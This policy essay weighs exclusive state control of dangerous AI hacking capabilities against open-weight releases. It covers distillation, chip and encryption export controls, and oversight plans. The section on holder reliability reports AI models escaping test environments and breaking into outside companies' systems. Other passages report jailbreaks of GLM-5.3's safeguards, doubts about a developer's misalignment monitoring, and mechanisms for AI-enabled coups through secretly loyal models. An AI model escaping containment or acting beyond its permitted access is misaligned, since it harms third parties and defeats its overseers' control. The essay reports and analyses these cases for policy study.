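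Mozilla publishes security fixes for Firefox before it ships them to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Loading a web page would have been enough to let an attacker read a user's files and steal their saved passwords. The experiment shows that anyone who downloads the model can get this ability, but not how many criminals have used it.

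In October 2026 a wave of critical vulnerabilities became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) asked whether the dangers he had doubted were now appearing. He thought the strain on emergency response teams looked like a sign that the system was working. Attackers and defenders both had better models by then, so a rise in disclosures could mean more attacks, more repairs or both. Investigators would learn more by tracing confirmed break-ins to particular models than by counting newly disclosed flaws.

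The sooner open models catch up, the sooner exclusive control should end. In the earlier invented example, exclusive control prevented $3 billion a year in losses from attacks and cost $2.5 billion a year in lost use and possible abuse. Suppose an equally capable open model appears after six months. Control then prevents only $1.5 billion in losses that year. It costs $2.5 billion if the law stays in force all year, but $1.25 billion if the law lapses when the open model appears. A law that stayed in force all year would need a lag of ten months to break even.

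### Distillation

Chinese developers publish most of the leading open models, and American officials say the developers partly copied them through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

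If the agencies are right, guarding the weights is not enough, because a rival could train on any answer a holder sells. This supports restricting access to a model's answers, but does not by itself support limiting the model to a single holder. Three licensed laboratories that checked their customers and watched for mass copying might lose no more than one laboratory that did the same.

Nobody has measured how much distillation shortened the lag. In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that one anonymous US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two anonymous people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare these developers with a similar laboratory that had never trained on the outputs of American models.

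The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did badly at exploiting flaws, possibly because American models refuse many hacking requests and so give few such answers to copy. If so, safeguards on closed models would slow the spread of dangerous skills in particular. But GLM-5.3 scored much better a month later, which is a reason not to rely on this effect. Z.ai said the model's hacking skills emerged in the later stages of its training, which may or may not have involved another model's answers.

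### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies have still built strong models. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems. Their lag behind American developers might have been shorter without the controls, but there is no unrestricted Chinese industry for comparison.

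One weakness was that Chinese laboratories could rent chips abroad without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag in Chinese models at up to nine months. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to rented chips abroad.

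These are predictions, and a company facing export controls has an interest in how people see the controls' effect. The rule is only a few weeks old, so no published lag can yet show whether it works. Even a longer lag in 2027 would be hard to interpret, because the US government began acting against distillation at about the same time as the rule. Comparing Chinese laboratories that depended on rented chips with those that did not could help separate the two causes.

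Chip controls aimed at China also have no effect on American developers. Going by Raschka's figures, if no Chinese open model had existed, the lag in December would have been about six months instead of three, because Amazon's Ergo would have been the leading open model. A domestic ban on publishing weights would have removed Ergo but left Kimi available, so it would not have lengthened the lag. An American government would need both chip controls and a publication ban to keep a capability exclusive for much longer than six months.

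### Encryption export controls in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to stop a software capability from spreading. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possibilities. Stronger encryption spread anyway. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting messages, and people abroad soon had copies. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations to break a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days.

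The government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000. By then courts had disagreed about whether encryption code was speech, software companies had complained for years about lost sales, and foreign firms were selling strong products. Because these pressures coincided, one cannot tell from the outcome which of them changed the policy.

The controls also did damage that outlasted them. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" encryption and that attackers could trick browsers into using it. The benefits are harder to observe because intelligence agencies would have kept them secret. Weak encryption in ordinary products may have let agencies read foreign messages for several more years. So although the controls failed to keep strong encryption from determined users, we can't conclude that they achieved nothing.

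A single programmer could write the encryption program PGP at home, but training a leading AI model takes a large data centre, which gives officials something physical to control. Once a developer publishes the model's weights, the two cases become much more alike, because people can copy the model as they copied PGP.

### Could governments lose the ability to act?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. He starts with a possible international agreement under which states would ban training above a computing threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and inspect one another.

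Several developments could make this unworkable. Smuggling and ordinary sales could spread chips too widely to trace. Developers could learn to train one model across many small clusters. Better algorithms could bring dangerous training below the threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a tenfold drop would take between just under seven months and about two years.

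Barnett thinks governments could overcome some obstacles, such as company lobbying or a rival's refusal to allow inspections. Other changes, such as better algorithms or the release of a dangerous model, would be almost impossible to undo. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models fit on an ordinary hard drive, at about a terabyte. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models within a year.

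Part of this argument counts against giving one holder exclusive control. Nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, so Barnett would prefer that no one train a catastrophically dangerous one. A sole holder might train such a model and keep it. A state that accepted his reasoning would have grounds for a ban that exempts no one, or for limiting the sole holder to models below the dangerous level.

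He also warns that no clear signal will mark the point of no return, and advises governments to act early. This is a forecast based on current trends, since nobody has yet observed a government losing control in this way. It best supports light measures. On Alexy's scale, a light interference is acceptable as long as the claim of danger is not evidently false, so governments could probably require reports on chip stockpiles and dangerous capabilities now. The same argument should not be enough to justify exclusive control, because if the absence of warning signs justified acting, no evidence could ever count against the restriction.

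Some of Barnett's proposals also conflict with current policy. He wants small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, because rented chips stay in large data centres that inspectors can find. The November rule makes renting harder for Chinese companies, which may give them more reason to smuggle chips or build their own.

### The 2024 plan for monitoring open weights

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models at the time or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act if a threshold was crossed.

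For each danger, officials would choose one or more indicators, set a threshold for each, and list possible responses. The indicators could be technical, such as a test score, or social, such as the availability of materials for a weapon. Officials would also track the "policymaking runway", the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it reaches an open one. They would test closed models partly to learn what open models could soon do.

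NTIA did not want to rely on a single number such as parameter count. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks with about a ninth as many parameters. NTIA also wanted officials to consider whether another measure, such as controlling physical materials, would reduce a danger more effectively. Restricting weights would place a substantial burden on open development and would need "significant evidence of risk".

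This plan suits the necessity test well. Officials who set a threshold in advance cannot easily adjust it to justify a decision they have already made, and having to list responses forces them to compare milder measures. The plan's main difficulty is that four to seven months would give a government little time to confirm a test result, write a rule and defend it in court.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report, but CAISI still does much of the first step. In one evaluation, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February. However, its evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 do not set a level at which the government would intervene.

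The administration's current review of new models is voluntary and apparently excludes open models. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new association of small technology companies. Officials had been considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

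Critics of a ban argue that people abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that criminals break gun laws too, and those laws still improve public safety. He thinks a ban would make dangerous models unattractive to ordinary companies, and that the United States could bargain for China's cooperation by making safety reviews a condition of selling in the American market. The comparison with gun laws, like the one with betting monopolies, is weaker when a single copy could cause a catastrophe.

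### Lost research, defence and competition

A court that accepted the danger would still have to weigh what would be lost under exclusive control. Open weights allow some work that is difficult through a company's server. AISI notes that users can run an open model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without fearing that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires the weights. Under exclusive control, outside researchers would need the holder's permission to study the model's faults.

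Defenders use open models as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. The case shows that an open model was useful in an emergency, but not whether a closed model would have worked as well.

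Z.ai argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to a few companies with closed models, Baptista and Chen of Reuters report. It also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects. Like Anthropic's totals from Project Glasswing, this figure comes from a company promoting its model. A court would want to know how many of the flaws the projects' maintainers had confirmed and fixed.

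The release of GLM-5.3 also had drawbacks. Z.ai let vetted partners test the model for two weeks before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, then bypassed its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but others can repeat the test because the weights are public. They acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

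Open models put pressure on prices. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, an open model, cost $6.12. At the lower price a small hospital could afford more security work, but a criminal could also afford more attacks, so a court should not count every saving on hacking as a benefit.

Competitors may also support restrictions for commercial reasons. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that American laboratories would have little reason to lobby against open models unless they saw them as a serious threat to business (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Mozilla itself promotes open software. The German judges who struck down Bavaria's limit on pharmacies suspected established pharmacists of a similar motive. Evidence of such a motive would justify examining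 a company's claims more closely, but the model it wants restricted could still be dangerous.

A monopoly could also drive customers abroad. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper open models. If the United States reserved a capability for one body and a foreign open model offered a similar one, American companies might come to depend on the foreign model.

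The total burden of a restriction depends on how broadly the law defines the capability. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster that builds its own speech models and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model on their phones. Neither needs a model that can break into networks, so a law limited to autonomous hacking would not affect them, but one that covered all open weights would.

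Dependence on one holder is risky even if the holder behaves well. For example, Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days in June, although users still had other models. Under exclusive control, a technical failure, a strike or a legal dispute could leave everyone without the capability.

The largest losses from restricting access may never be visible, because nobody can count the flaws that excluded researchers would have found. A government could get better evidence by introducing access gradually. If 200 qualified security teams applied and the capability's holder could admit only 100 at first, it could choose them by lot. Comparing how many serious flaws the two groups fixed over three months would give a fair estimate of how many fixes exclusion prevents. Officials could also compare misuse, although rare abuses would be hard to detect in so small a group.

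### The holder's own reliability

The companies most likely to become a sole holder have already lost control of models during tests. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face and the four Claude incidents described earlier, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because an outside testing company, Irregular, had misconfigured a test. The model then altered another company's internal systems. According to MacCarthy, Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it had opened the model to customers. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*). Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment but did not enter anyone else's systems.

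These incidents establish that the danger is real at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, but not which company is safest. A developer with good monitoring may report more incidents than one that fails to notice them, and a count means little without the number of tests. A useful comparison would give each company's escapes per thousand tests of similar difficulty, with outside inspectors checking the logs.

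Regulators can now ask why one developer's containment failed when another's worked. Exclusive control would leave them no similar organisation against which to judge the single holder's record, but it would also reduce the number of laboratories where an accident could happen. The government would have to show that this benefit outweighed the loss of a comparison.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer did not intend. In October, METR published an outside review of this claim, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause such harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It considered Anthropic's report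 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

That reason for reassurance would no longer hold if a state wanted exclusive control, because the holder's model would then be exceptionally capable. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A court or regulator that relied on a holder's public reports could therefore be misled even if every statement in them was true. METR reviewed only one company, so its findings do not show that another developer, or a government laboratory, would do better.

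### Exclusive control and the risk of a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the danger that a reliable AI system could still serve an untrustworthy owner. In the past, anyone trying to seize a state has needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and those people could refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work instead.

They describe three ways this could help a small group. A head of state or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obeyed only that person. Somebody could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and that model could then be deployed in government or military systems. A few people could have exclusive access to capabilities that were useful in a coup, such as hacking, weapons design or strategic planning. Giving one organization exclusive control of a capability would deliberately create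 this third situation, and the people who ran the organization would have the privileged access.

The analysis explains how such a coup could happen, but no observed case shows how likely one is, so it cannot be used to estimate *q*, the extra yearly chance of abuse in the earlier comparison of losses. A court should treat it as it would a government's account of an AI-assisted epidemic that has not happened, so if a plausible mechanism is enough for one danger to count, it should be enough for the other. Experiments could strengthen the case, for instance by testing whether auditors can find a secret loyalty that other researchers have planted in a model.

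Davidson and his colleagues recommend rules against using AI to seize power, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to powerful capabilities for several independent parties. A state with exclusive control could adopt the first two, but the third is harder to reconcile with exclusivity. Dividing the access keys between separate bodies, a safeguard suggested earlier, would share authority over the model without creating more copies. But those bodies would need their own technical staff and direct access to the records, or they would have to rely on the holder's account of what its model was doing.
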